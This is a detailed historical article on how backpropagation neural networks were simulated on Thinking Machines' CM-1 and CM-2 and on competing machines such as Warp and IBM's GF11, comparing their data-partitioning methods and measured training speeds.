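# Neural network simulation on the Connection Machine

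## The Connection Machine and backpropagation before 1987

The Connection Machine was a parallel computer that Thinking Machines Corporation built in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its first two models, the CM-1 (1986) and the CM-2 (1987), had up to 65,536 simple processors that each worked on one bit at a time. From 1987 onwards, researchers used these machines to train artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by links with numerical weights. A network learns by adjusting these weights, usually through backpropagation, which uses the errors in the network's output to calculate how each weight should change. In *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987), Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg described the first program to run backpropagation on a fine-grained parallel computer, meaning one with a large number of very small processors.

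W. Daniel Hillis invented the Connection Machine for a branch of artificial intelligence other than neural networks. Its name refers to the links between its processors, which software can rearrange, rather than to connections between neurons.

### A machine for semantic networks

In *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Hillis (1981) proposed a computer for searching semantic networks, which store facts as labelled graphs. For example, a link labelled "colour of" might join the node "apple" to the node "red", and a link labelled "kind of" might join "crab-apple" to "apple". A program following both links can infer that crab-apples are red. On a serial computer, such searches often take longer as the network grows, and Hillis complained that this made programs slower as they became smarter. He wanted programs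 to use a few million facts instead of the few hundred they used at the time. He therefore proposed giving every node and link its own small processor and memory, so that a search could spread through the whole network at once.

Each cell in this design had about 150 bits of memory, enough for some one-bit markers and the addresses of a few other cells. A node with many links was represented by a balanced tree of cells. The machine was "designed for symbol manipulation, not number crunching". Hillis thought that similar designs might suit numerical work, but he had no plans to look into it. The idea owed most to Scott Fahlman's NETL, a proposed machine that would search a semantic network by passing markers along its links. In his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1985) credited Fahlman's thesis with inspiring the project.

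### The CM-1 as built

Hillis founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine. In *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, Tucker and Robertson date the first full 65,536-processor machine to November 1985 and the commercial launch to April 1986.

The full machine had 4,096 custom chips, each holding 16 processors. Every processor had 4,096 bits of memory on separate chips, for a total of 32 megabytes. In one basic step, a processor read two bits from its memory and a third from a one-bit register called a flag, computed two new bits from them, and wrote one to memory and the other to a flag. The step took 0.75 microseconds. To add two 32-bit numbers, the processor repeated it 32 times, using a flag to hold the carry, which took about 24 microseconds. The machine's speed came entirely from the number of processors working at once. Tucker and Robertson give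 a total of 2,000 million additions a second, while Hillis had given about 1,000 million in the thesis. Multiplication was far slower. By the schoolbook method of shifting and adding, a 32-bit product takes 32 additions, or roughly three quarters of a millisecond. Slow multiplication was a serious handicap for neural networks, though the CM-2's floating-point units later eased it.

The processors all followed a single program, which ran on an ordinary computer called the front end. The front end sent instructions such as "add these two fields" to a controller, which broke them into one-bit steps and broadcast the steps to every processor. This arrangement is called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). A processor skipped an instruction if its "context flag" was off. *Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) gives the example of an addition that only the odd-numbered processors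 perform. Programs with many branches waste time this way because the machine has to go through every branch in turn. A neural network wastes little time because its units all do the same calculation.

A program could also use more processors than the machine had. The software split each real processor's memory among several virtual processors and ran them in turn. With a million data elements, each real processor simulated 16 virtual ones, and the program ran at about a sixteenth of the speed. Each virtual processor also had only a sixteenth of the memory, which on the CM-1 would have been 256 bits, enough for eight 32-bit numbers.

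The hardest part of the design was communication. The 4,096 chips formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a 12-bit number, and a wire connected any two chips whose numbers differed in exactly one bit, so no chip was more than 12 wires from any other. Each chip contained a router that passed messages along these wires. A message carried a relative address, with a 1 for every bit in which the current chip's number differed from the destination's. The router went through the 12 dimensions in order. If the matching bit of a message's address was 1, the router sent the message along that dimension's wire and changed that bit to 0. A message had arrived when its address was all zeros. If two messages needed the same wire, one waited in a buffer for the next round. If the buffers were full, the router sent a message out along any free wire, even one leading away from its destination.

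*Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System* (Stanfill, 1987) reports that delivering 65,536 32-bit messages, each to a different processor, took 800 microseconds. That is as long as 33 additions, so programmers had good reason to move data as little as possible. For simple regular patterns, the machine also had a grid connecting each processor to its four neighbours, which Tucker and Robertson found to be about six times faster than the router.

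Stanfill used neural networks as the example of the most difficult kind of traffic, because a neuron may receive messages from several hundred others and send messages to as many. Blelloch had suggested first making the required number of copies of each message, then routing the copies one to one, and reversing the procedure to gather results. The messages then took about twice the basic time, after 16 milliseconds of preparation. That preparation is hard to justify for a pattern that keeps changing, but a neural network normally keeps the same links throughout training, so a simulator would have to do it only once.

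Fast copying and adding of this sort rests on an operation called a scan. A scan takes a row of numbers and returns their running totals; in MIT's *Parallel Prefix*, a set of lecture notes, the numbers 1 to 8 become 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36. One processor working alone needs seven additions, one after another. The method in Hillis and Steele's article needs three steps if each number has its own processor:

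| Step | Values in the eight processors |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Add the value one place to the left | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |
| Add the value two places to the left | 1, 3, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 |
| Add the value four places to the left | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36 |

Each step doubles how much of the row a running total covers, so 65,536 numbers need only 16 steps. Hillis and Steele timed this sum at about 200 microseconds, a quarter of the time the router takes for a general delivery. Any associative operation can replace addition. If the operation is "keep the value from the left", the scan copies the first processor's value to all the others.

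### Early contacts with neural networks

Neural network researchers knew of Hillis's proposal before the machine existed, but at first had little use for it. In *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) classified parallel machines by the kind of signal their elements exchange. Marker-passing machines, such as NETL, send single bits. Value-passing machines send numbers and do simple arithmetic on them. Message-passing machines, the class in which they put Hillis's design, send messages of any complexity. They considered this class the most powerful, but also complex, prone to congestion and implausible as a detailed model of the brain, and did not discuss it further.

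They were more interested in value passing. Their planned Thistle machine would multiply each value by the weight on the link it travelled along and add up the values that met at a node, which is very nearly the arithmetic of a neural network. But Thistle had "no known learning procedure", so they looked instead to the Boltzmann machine, a related network of randomly switching units whose weights could learn. The classes in their scheme were less separate than they looked, because a message-passing machine can imitate a value-passing one. Hillis and Steele explain that a program on the Connection Machine could have messages bound for the same place added together on delivery.

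Another contact came through the physicist Richard Feynman, who spent the summer of 1983 working at Thinking Machines. Hillis recalls in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* that Feynman started a series of seminars on possible uses of the computer and invited John Hopfield of Caltech to give the first. A Hopfield network consists of two-state units joined by links that have the same weight in both directions. Each unit switches on when the weighted sum of the other units' states exceeds its threshold. The weights store patterns as low points of a quantity called energy, so a network started from a damaged pattern settles into a similar stored pattern as its units switch one at a time.

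Feynman then worked out in some detail a program for running such a network on the planned machine. It assigned one processor to each neuron and stored the weights of that neuron's links in the processor's memory. According to Hillis, all the processors could work at once with 100 percent efficiency, hundreds of times faster than a conventional computer. On the CM-1 as built, this would have been possible only for a network with few links per neuron. If each of 65,536 neurons were linked to every other, each processor would need to store some 65,000 weights, which would take sixteen times its memory even at one bit per weight. With eight-bit weights, the largest fully linked network would have had about 500 neurons, leaving more than 99 percent of the processors idle.

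Feynman's program for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the forces between quarks, had more effect on the company. He simulated the program's operation by hand and concluded that the Connection Machine, even without floating-point hardware, would outperform a computer that Caltech was building solely for quantum chromodynamics. From then on he pushed the company towards numerical work. In his 1985 thesis, Hillis still presented the machine mainly as a tool for symbolic artificial intelligence, but he remarked in a bibliography note that Hopfield's type of network "fits very well" with the machine.

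### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, the learning procedure that Thistle had lacked, became widely known in 1986 through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, describe it as a procedure for layered networks of deterministic units and attribute its power to its ability to discover useful internal representations. These form in the hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs. The procedure uses gradient descent. In Hinton's account, each connection computes the derivative of the network's overall error with respect to its own strength, then changes that strength in the direction that reduces the error.

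Take a network of three layers, with inputs $x_i$, hidden units $h_j$ and outputs $y_k$. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_{kj}$ the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. In the forward pass each unit adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad y_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j v_{kj}\,h_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

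The training example supplies the correct output $t_k$, and the error of the whole network is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (t_k - y_k)^2$. Differentiating $E$ gives an error signal for each output unit:

$$\delta_k = (t_k - y_k)\,y_k(1-y_k)$$

No example supplies a correct value for a hidden unit. Its error signal has to come from the outputs it feeds, each in proportion to the weight between them, and this backward flow gives the method its name:

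$$\varepsilon_j = h_j(1-h_j)\sum_k v_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Every weight then changes by the error signal at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end, scaled by a small constant $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\Delta v_{kj} = \eta\,\delta_k h_j, \qquad \Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,\varepsilon_j x_i$$

Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding. A network with 200 inputs, 80 hidden units and 25 outputs has 18,000 weights. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, but only 105 evaluations of $\sigma$. The backward pass takes 20,000 multiplications and as many additions, 18,000 of each to compute the weight changes and 2,000 of each to carry the errors back from the output units to the hidden units. A faster simulator therefore has to multiply faster or keep more of its processors multiplying at once.

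### Dividing the work and measuring the speed

There are two basic ways to spread these multiplications over many processors. Network partitioning divides one network among the processors, each of which holds some of its units or weights. The processors all work on the same training example and must exchange activities and error signals at every layer. Feynman's layout for the Hopfield network used this method, with one unit per processor. Giving each weight its own processor spreads the memory more evenly, but the sums must then be gathered from hundreds of processors, the kind of communication that Stanfill had singled out as the hardest.

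In data partitioning, every processor runs the whole network on a different training example. The processors exchange no data until the end, when the machine adds up the weight changes from all the examples. This method is mathematically exact for pooled update, in which the weights change only after a whole batch, because the derivative of a summed error is the sum of the derivatives. It does not suit online update, in which the weights change after each example and the next example must use the new weights. A single CM-1 processor also could not hold a copy of the example network, whose 18,000 weights, at 16 bits each, would fill the memories of 70 processors. However, under SIMD control all the processors need the same weight at the same moment, so the front end can broadcast it to them. A simulator can also combine the two methods by running several copies of the network, each on its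 own group of processors.

Published speeds use two measures that differ greatly. Interconnections per second (IPS) counts only the multiply-and-add operations of the forward pass, so it measures how fast a trained network runs. Connections per second in training counts the weights processed through both the forward and backward passes, so a network of 18,000 weights that learns from 1,000 examples a second trains at 18 million connections per second. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) used the training measure when they reported 900 million connections per second on the GF11, an experimental IBM machine. They tested it with NETtalk, the network Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987).

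Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues measured one program on a CM-2 with 65,536 processors. It ran the forward pass at 180 million IPS and trained at 40 million weight updates per second, which they abbreviated as WUPS. The forward pass was therefore four and a half times as fast as training. Multiplications alone would account for a factor of three at most, since each weight requires one in the forward pass and no more than two in the backward pass. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from moving data and storing results.

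## The first network simulators on the CM-1, 1987 to 1988

Blelloch and Rosenberg's program partitioned the network by giving every unit and every weight its own processor. Feynman's plan of one processor per neuron suited the router badly. Tomboulian explains in *Introduction to a System for Implementing Neural Net Connections on SIMD Architectures* that the router delivers one message at a time from each processor. A processor representing a neuron with 60 outgoing links would have to send 60 messages one after another, whereas 60 processors representing the links can all send at once.

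### One processor for each weight

Robert Buchanan adopted the layout for a program meant to recognise targets in images, and he describes it in detail in *Automatic Target Recognition on the Connection Machine*. The processors form one long row, with the input layer first, then the hidden layer, then the output layer. Each unit's processor has the processors for its incoming links just before it and those for its outgoing links just after it. Every link therefore appears twice, once beside the sending unit and once beside the receiving unit. The outgoing copy stores the address of the incoming copy.

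The program relies on segmented scans, which restart wherever a flag marks a new segment. For example, if new segments start at the first, fifth, sixth and eighth places in the row 3, 6, 2, 8, 2, −1, 2, 1, a segmented adding scan produces 3, 9, 11, 19, 2, −1, 1, 1. If each segment holds the links of one unit, a single instruction computes the sums for all the units, however many links each has. Without segmented scans, the program would have to step through the links and keep count of how many each unit had.

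The forward pass then goes as follows:

1. A copying scan spreads each unit's activation to the processors for its outgoing links.
2. Each of these processors sends the activation through the router to its twin beside the receiving unit.
3. The twin multiplies the activation by the weight.
4. An adding scan totals the products, and each unit computes its new activation from its total.

A program can also multiply before sending, with the same result. For the backward pass, the scans run in the opposite direction. One scan copies each unit's error signal to its incoming links, the router carries the errors back to the outgoing twins, and another scan adds up the weighted errors at the sending unit. The processor for an incoming link receives the activation from one end of the link and the error signal from the other, the only two values it needs to compute the weight change.

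One cycle of these steps moves activations forward by one layer, so an example takes two cycles to cross a network with one hidden layer. To keep all the links busy, the program fed in a new example while the previous one was still on its way to the output, and it pipelined the errors the same way.

### NETtalk on the CM-1

Blelloch and Rosenberg demonstrated the program on NETtalk, which Rosenberg had helped to create. The network takes seven letters of text at a time as input and outputs the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. Of the 26 output units, 21 represent features of speech sounds, such as voicing or vowel height, and five represent stress and syllable boundaries.

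Sejnowski and Rosenberg had trained one version on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. Its output sounded like babbling at first, became understandable after ten passes through the text, and had 95 percent of the sounds correct after 50. On 439 words from the same child outside the training text, it got 78 percent correct. Training took a few days on a VAX minicomputer, where a network of 10,000 weights learned from about two letters a second. Sejnowski and Rosenberg said they stopped at a seven-letter window partly because their computing resources were limited.

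The version that became the speed test had 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections. These were 12,180 weights between the input and hidden layers, 1,560 between the hidden and output layers, and 86 adjustable thresholds, which the simulators treated as weights from an extra unit that is always on.

A quarter-size CM-1, with 16,384 processors, trained NETtalk at 2.6 million connections per second, or about 190 letters per second. The same program reached 13 million connections per second on a full machine with a larger network. The comparison table in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) puts the Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, at 7 million. *Network learning on the connection machine* states that the program ran at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2. That is consistent with the figure for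 the full CM-1, but the quarter-size machine training NETtalk was much slower than the Cray-2.

NETtalk ran on 16,384 processors, although it would need nearly 28,000 with two per weight and one per unit. Nathan Brown remarks in *Neural Network Implementation Approaches for the Connection Machine* that the program overlapped the weights of connected units. This probably explains how the network fitted, since it would need only about 14,100 processors if the two copies of each link shared one.

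Blelloch and Rosenberg also said the Connection Machine could simulate networks of up to 16 million links, or about 244 for each of its 65,536 processors. A CM-1 processor's memory would leave fewer than 17 bits per link for the weight, activation, error and address of the twin. The figure is therefore probably for the CM-2, whose processors had at least sixteen times as much memory.

Blelloch and Rosenberg found that communication between processors limited the program's speed more than the speed of the processors themselves. NETtalk has only 264 units that send activations, including one that is always on, but the program made 13,826 copies of those activations and sent each copy separately to the far end of its link. Witbrock and Zagha describe the general trade-off. If a simulator divides only the units among processors, the processors need different programs, because units differ in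 their connections. If it also divides the weights, it can run on a SIMD machine, since all weights are treated alike, but communication increases further. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, later avoided most of this traffic by moving data mainly between neighbouring processors.

Tomboulian, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, proposed doing without the router. Her method went back to one neuron per processor and gave each link a fixed path through neighbouring processors, with a fixed time slot for every step, so that no two messages could collide. Since routers took up much of the chip area, a machine without them could have had many more processors. In tests on the Connection Machine, the time for one round of messages appeared to grow with the product of the average number of links per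 neuron and the greatest distance between two processors. That is tolerable for sparse networks, but Tomboulian acknowledged that the method would be impractical for dense ones. NETtalk is dense, because its layers are fully connected. The tests covered only message delivery, not a working neural network.

### Brown's comparison of two layouts

Brown, who worked for MRJ/Perkin Elmer, put two layouts on the same 16,384 processors, and comparing them indicates how much speed the scans and the extra processors added. He illustrated the layouts with a small network of three input, two hidden and four output units, with 14 links.

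The first layout, the edge list, uses 14 processors, one per link. Each stores its link's weight and the numbers of the two units the link connects, while the front end keeps the activations in an ordinary array. To update the first hidden unit, the front end switches on the three processors whose links lead to it. They multiply their weights by the incoming activations, and the machine adds up the products. The front end turns the sum into a new activation, switches on the four processors whose links lead away from the unit, and broadcasts the value to them. It then repeats the process for the next unit. At most four of the 14 processors are active at once while the activations are being updated, though all 14 can change their weights together.

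Brown estimated that the updating time for a network with two layers of $n$ units would grow as $n^2$, as on a serial computer. This looks too high for a network that fits on the machine. The layout still handles units one after another, but adding $n$ products in a tree takes only about $\log_2 n$ steps. Updating $n$ units should therefore take about $n\log_2 n$ steps, plus an exchange with the front end for each unit.

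Brown's second layout, the composite, follows the same plan as Blelloch and Rosenberg's program, but without the overlapping. In the small network, each input unit takes three processors (one for itself and two for its outgoing links), each hidden unit takes eight, and each output unit takes three. The network therefore needs 37 processors instead of 14. An update consists of five selections of processors, a copying scan, a multiplication, a transfer through the router and an adding scan. These nine steps update all the units in a layer of any size at once. Brown counted each scan as a single step, although a scan's time grows slowly with the length of the row.

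For the timings Brown used fully linked Hopfield networks. Each network stored two patterns and then tried to match five test patterns to them. The number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so the larger networks soon outgrew the machine and each real processor had to simulate several virtual ones:

| Units | Links | Virtual processors per real one, edge list | Virtual processors per real one, composite |
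|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,032 | 1 | 1 |
| 81 | 6,480 | 1 | 1 |
| 121 | 14,520 | 1 | 2 |
| 169 | 28,392 | 2 | 4 |
| 256 | 65,280 | 4 | 8 |
| 361 | 129,960 | 8 | 16 |

The composite layout updated about ten times as many connections per second as the edge list. Both rates count only forward updates, so they are not comparable with the training speeds for NETtalk. They also exclude the time the front end spent interpreting Brown's Lisp program.

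Both layouts became faster as the networks grew, but slowed down beyond four virtual processors per real one for the edge list and two for the composite. A decline is unavoidable for the edge list, because the machine makes a separate pass over the links for every unit, and each pass takes longer once virtual processors have to take turns on a real one. The composite's decline is harder to explain. If twice as many links took twice as long, its speed in connections per second would level off rather than fall. Message congestion is a plausible cause, since Brown warned that the machine had to handle messages one by one if too many piled up at the same processor. Buchanan, writing about the CM-2, says by contrast that the machine peaks with many virtual processors per real one, because it then decodes each instruction once and applies it many times, but this speeds up arithmetic without reducing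 congestion in the router.

Brown recommended the composite layout, but with no more than two virtual processors per real one. On his 16,384 processors, that meant a Hopfield network of roughly 121 units.

### Warp and the switch to data partitioning

In 1988 Warp, a machine with ten processors, overtook the CM-1 at training NETtalk. Warp was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and sold by General Electric for about $350,000. Its processors, called cells, were connected in a line and passed data quickly to their neighbours. Each cell had its own program and could carry out up to 10 million floating-point operations a second, so Warp did not have the CM-1's trouble with multiplication.

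Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, began with network partitioning. Each cell held a tenth of the units in every layer, along with the weights of their outgoing links. Partial sums travelled down the line of cells, each cell adding its share, and the last cell returned the totals to the cells that needed them. But all the weights had to fit in the cells' own memories, fetching them limited the speed, and irregular patterns of links made it difficult to divide the work equally.

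In March 1988 they started on a version that used data partitioning. Nine cells each ran the whole network on ten different examples, while the weights came from a larger memory outside the line of cells. Each time a weight arrived, a cell used it for all ten of its examples, so it fetched far less data for each multiplication. The tenth cell added up the changes and updated the weights. Each example now took 0.82 milliseconds, a rate of about 17 million connections per second.

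Pomerleau and colleagues described Warp as eight times faster than the CM-1 on NETtalk. That ratio compares total running times, including loading the data, of about eight minutes for the CM-1 and less than one for Warp. Once both machines were running steadily, the ratio was 6.5. They noted that the Connection Machine figure was for the CM-1 because nobody yet had a backpropagation program for the more powerful CM-2. They also noted that it was for only 16,384 processors, because NETtalk had too few weights to occupy more. On a larger network, the full CM-1 reached 13 million connections per second, not far behind Warp.

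Another difference is that Warp changed its weights once every 90 examples. Pomerleau and colleagues considered this harmless because each change is small compared with the weight. But Witbrock and Zagha point out that NETtalk benefits from frequent updates and can learn its task in ten passes through the examples if the weights change after each one. A simulator that pools its updates may need more passes, which may offset some of its advantage in connections per second. The loss was probably modest with 90 examples per update, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg had themselves updated the weights only after each word.

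Carnegie Mellon was already putting Warp's speed to practical use. It had fitted a van called NAVLAB with a Warp, a video camera and a laser rangefinder, and Pomerleau and colleagues were training a network to find the road for the van. The network had 1,125 input units for brightness and distance, 84 hidden units, 126 output units for the position of the road, and 105,084 connections. Training consisted of 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated road images and took about 3.5 hours of computing, or five hours including the time to generate and load the images. For the same computation, a full CM-1 at 13 million connections per second would have needed about four and a half hours, and the Ridge 32, the minicomputer on which Sejnowski and Rosenberg had run NETtalk, about seven weeks.

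## Faster training on the CM-2, 1989 to 1992

The CM-2 was much faster than the CM-1 at arithmetic, but hardly faster at sending messages in irregular patterns. According to Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987), customers could add a floating-point unit for every 32 processors, which made floating-point calculations more than 20 times faster. A full machine with these units could do up to 4,000 million multiplications a second. Its router delivered about 80 million 32-bit messages a second in a random pattern, almost exactly the rate Stanfill had reported earlier. The machine could do about 50 multiplications in the time it took to deliver one message, so a program like Blelloch and Rosenberg's, which sends a message for every weight, would have left the new units idle most of the time.

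Each floating-point unit consisted of two chips, one to fetch numbers from memory and one to calculate. An operation such as a multiplication went through five stages:

1. The first chip fetches the first number for each of its 32 processors.
2. It passes these on while fetching the second numbers.
3. It passes on the second numbers, and the other chip multiplies each pair.
4. The results return to the first chip.
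5. The first chip writes them to memory.

When each real processor simulated several virtual ones, the stages overlapped. With 32 virtual processors per real one, an operation took 98 stages instead of 160. The peak speed of 4,000 million is based on this ratio.

Each processor had 65,536 bits of memory, 16 times as much as on the CM-1, for a total of 512 megabytes. The 32 processors that shared a floating-point unit could also share 32-bit numbers. Each processor's memory held one bit of the number, and all 32 processors could use the number as if it were their own. Programmers could arrange the processors in a grid with any number of dimensions, while the CM-1 had offered only two.

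### One column of the network per processor

Zhang and colleagues at Thinking Machines designed a backpropagation program around these features. They explained it using a three-layer network with $m$ units per layer on $m$ processors. Processor $j$ holds input unit $j$, hidden unit $j$ and output unit $j$, which form one column of the network, and the weights on all links into that hidden unit and output unit.

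In the forward pass, each processor multiplies the input value it holds by the matching weight and adds the product to its hidden unit's total. It then sends the input value to its left neighbour, and the leftmost processor sends its value round to the rightmost. After $m$ such cycles, every input value has visited every processor. With three units per layer, the additions to the hidden units' totals are:

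| Cycle | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_{11}x_1$ | $w_{22}x_2$ | $w_{33}x_3$ |
| 2 | $w_{12}x_2$ | $w_{23}x_3$ | $w_{31}x_1$ |
| 3 | $w_{13}x_3$ | $w_{21}x_1$ | $w_{32}x_2$ |

Each column now contains the full weighted sum for one hidden unit. The processors apply $\sigma$ to the sums and repeat the procedure for the output layer, this time rotating the hidden units' activities.

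The backward pass needs a small change. Hidden unit $j$ requires the sum $\sum_k v_{kj}\delta_k$, but the weight $v_{kj}$ is in processor $k$, with the output unit it leads to. Zhang and colleagues therefore rotated the sums instead of the error signals, which would have reached processors that lack the right weights. Each hidden unit sends out a running total that starts at zero. Processor $k$ adds $v_{kj}\delta_k$ when the total reaches it, and after $m$ moves the completed total is back where it started.

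The processors rotate the activities again to change the weights. Each processor already holds the error signals of its own units, so it can calculate one weight change per layer each time a new activity arrives.

All three steps repeat the same cycle of multiplying, adding and rotating. The three operations took about equal time on a CM-2 of any size, so communication took only about a third of the total. Rotation is faster than using the router because values move in a regular pattern, one place at a time between neighbours, and need no addresses.

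### Copies that share their weights

A network a few hundred units wide would occupy only a small part of a full CM-2. Zhang and colleagues filled the rest with copies of the network, each processing a different training example. Their program partitioned the network within each copy and the training data across copies.

They grouped the copies into blocks of 32 that shared one set of weights, with each processor storing one bit of every weight in its column. For a network with 256 units in each of three layers, sharing reduces the weight storage per processor from 512 32-bit weights, a quarter of its memory, to 512 bits.

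Sharing also removed the need to add up the weight changes within a block. Each copy could add its changes directly to the shared weights, because a staggered schedule kept any two copies from changing the same weight at the same moment. In the first round, copy 1 changed the first weight leading into each unit, copy 2 changed the second, and so on. Every copy then moved on by one weight, returning to the first weight after the last. Only the totals of different blocks still had to be combined, which took well under 1 percent of the running time.

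### From 2.5 million to 180 million

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, using a network that cleaned up 16-by-16-pixel images of letters, digits and other characters. The network had 256 inputs, 128 hidden units and 256 outputs, and it learned to reproduce each of 64 characters given as input. After about 400 training cycles, it could restore most of the characters when 30 percent of the pixels had random values.

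The network had $256\times128 + 128\times256 = 65{,}536$ weights. The machine ran 64 copies, one for each character, and a full training cycle took 1.66 seconds:

$$\frac{65{,}536 \times 64}{1.66} \approx 2.5\ \text{million weight updates per second}$$

At that rate, 400 cycles take about 11 minutes. The 64 copies have 256 columns each, or 16,384 in total, so each physical processor must have acted as four virtual processors.

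This was the only speed that they measured. They calculated the better-known figures for a machine with 65,536 processors, on the assumption that 16 times as many processors could run 16 times as many copies in almost the same time. The only addition was a little more communication between blocks. Combining two blocks had taken 0.0023 seconds, and combining 32 would take five times as long, because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks:

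$$\frac{16 \times 65{,}536 \times 64}{1.66 + 0.0115} \approx 40\ \text{million weight updates per second}$$

The forward pass had taken 22 percent of the time on the small machine. Dividing 40 million by 0.22 gives about 180 million interconnections per second for the forward pass alone.

The extrapolation is arithmetically reasonable, since adding processors under SIMD control does not slow down the others. But a full machine would need 1,024 training examples to keep all its copies in use, and the character task had only 64.

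Zhang and colleagues compared the CM-2 with other computers, listing it at 180 million and Warp at 17 million. The CM-2 appears more than ten times as fast because its figure is for the forward pass, while they marked Warp's as weight updates per second. The training speeds are 40 million for the CM-2 and 17 million for Warp, a ratio of 2.4, and only Warp's was measured.

Even 40 million updates a second used only 5 percent of the CM-2's peak speed. Witbrock and Zagha count four arithmetic operations in training for each weight on a link from an input unit and six for any other weight. That averages five per weight for the character network, so 40 million updates a second amount to 200 million operations a second.

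### One training example per processor

Robert Farber and Alan Lapedes at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been using a faster method since 1988. Farber described it in *Efficiently modeling neural networks on massively parallel computers*, a talk printed in NASA's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Neural Networks and Fuzzy Logic* (1993). He argued that running time usually depends more on the number of training examples than on the number of units, because a network needs far more examples than weights to do well on new data. His program therefore gave each processor one example instead of one part of the network.

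The weights stayed in the front end. To calculate a hidden unit's activity, the front end broadcast the unit's threshold, which every processor stored as the start of a sum. It then broadcast the first weight, with an instruction to multiply it by the first input and add the product to the sum. Each processor did this with its own example, so a single instruction updated the sums for up to 65,536 examples. According to Farber, a broadcast took one clock cycle, no longer than fetching a number from memory.

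As in any data partitioning, the processors communicate only to add up their results. On a full machine this takes about 16 steps for every weight. A processor with several examples can add up their contributions first, so these global sums take up a smaller share of the running time as the training set grows.

Broadcasting the weights also meant that the processors did not have to store them. At 32 bits each, NETtalk's weights would have filled the memories of nearly seven processors. Each processor stored only its example and the activities and errors calculated from it, which for NETtalk took about 400 numbers, or a fifth of the processor's memory.

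If even this did not fit, the program merged the memories of neighbouring processors. When the first processor needed a number that the second one held, the second copied it to a reserved location and shifted it to the first, which did the calculation. This transfer was up to a thousand times faster than using the router. With two processors merged, only half of the machine could calculate at once, and with three only a third. Farber considered this loss acceptable because most problems required few mergers.

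The front end also ran an ordinary serial program that calculated the next set of weights from the total error and its gradient, which the Connection Machine supplied. Farber's group usually used the conjugate gradient method, which takes earlier steps into account in setting each new direction. Users could substitute their own methods.

A problem with many examples takes essentially as long as a problem with one only if each example has its own processor. Farber wrote that this would be true of a problem with 250,000 examples, but a full CM-2 needs four rounds of calculation for that many, which is still very few for so much data. For problems with fewer than about 8,000 examples, Farber's group generally preferred a conventional vector supercomputer.

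### How fast was Farber's method?

Thinking Machines timed the method at 1.3 billion interconnections per second on a full CM-2. Farber credited this result to Singer (1990), *Implementations of artificial neural networks on the Connection Machine*. Farber called the timed program "our code", while Witbrock and Zagha attributed it to Alexander Singer, who they said had worked from Farber's algorithm.

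The figure of 1.3 billion connections per second almost certainly refers to the forward pass. Farber equated it with about 3 gigaflops (billion floating-point operations per second), which fits one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training at that rate would have required at least 5 gigaflops, more than the CM-2's peak for ordinary additions and multiplications.

Witbrock and Zagha estimated the training speed at 400 to 650 million connections per second, using figures Singer had given them. That is between a third and a half of 1.3 billion, as one would expect if training takes two to three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It is also at least ten times the speed Zhang and colleagues had calculated for the same machine.

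NETtalk would not have benefited fully, because its training set in Witbrock and Zagha's tests had 12,022 examples, enough for only 18 percent of the processors. Leaving the rest idle saves no time, so the speed would have been at most about 70 to 120 million connections per second. The program by Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer examples to fill the machine, 1,024 for the character network, because it also divided each network among 64 real processors.

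### The GF11

Witbrock and Zagha achieved the highest measured training speed of the period on the GF11, which IBM had designed for quantum chromodynamics. Like the CM-2, it was a SIMD machine, but it had only 566 processors, each capable of 20 million floating-point operations a second. Each processor had over two megabytes of memory, compared with eight kilobytes for a CM-2 processor, so each could hold a complete copy of NETtalk and a share of the training examples.

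With 356 working processors, the GF11 trained NETtalk at 901 million connections per second. A pass through all 12,022 examples took less than a fifth of a second. The arithmetic ran at 3.8 gigaflops, more than half the peak for that number of processors.

The method of adding up the weight changes greatly affected this speed. Witbrock and Zagha first connected the processors in a ring and passed the changes round it, which took as many steps as there were processors. They then switched to the doubling method from Hillis and Steele's article, which needs only 8 steps for 256 processors. The two methods were about equally fast with 16 processors. With 256, the ring reached 180 million connections per second and the doubling method 753 million. The ring had reached 222 million with 128 processors, so adding more had slowed it down.

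### Connections per second and learning speed

The GF11 reached 901 million by changing the weights only once per pass through the training set, the most extreme form of pooled update. With online update, NETtalk needs ten passes, during which the weights change 120,220 times. Ten fully pooled passes would change them only ten times. Each pooled change is based on much better information about the overall error, but Witbrock and Zagha thought ten changes were unlikely to be enough.

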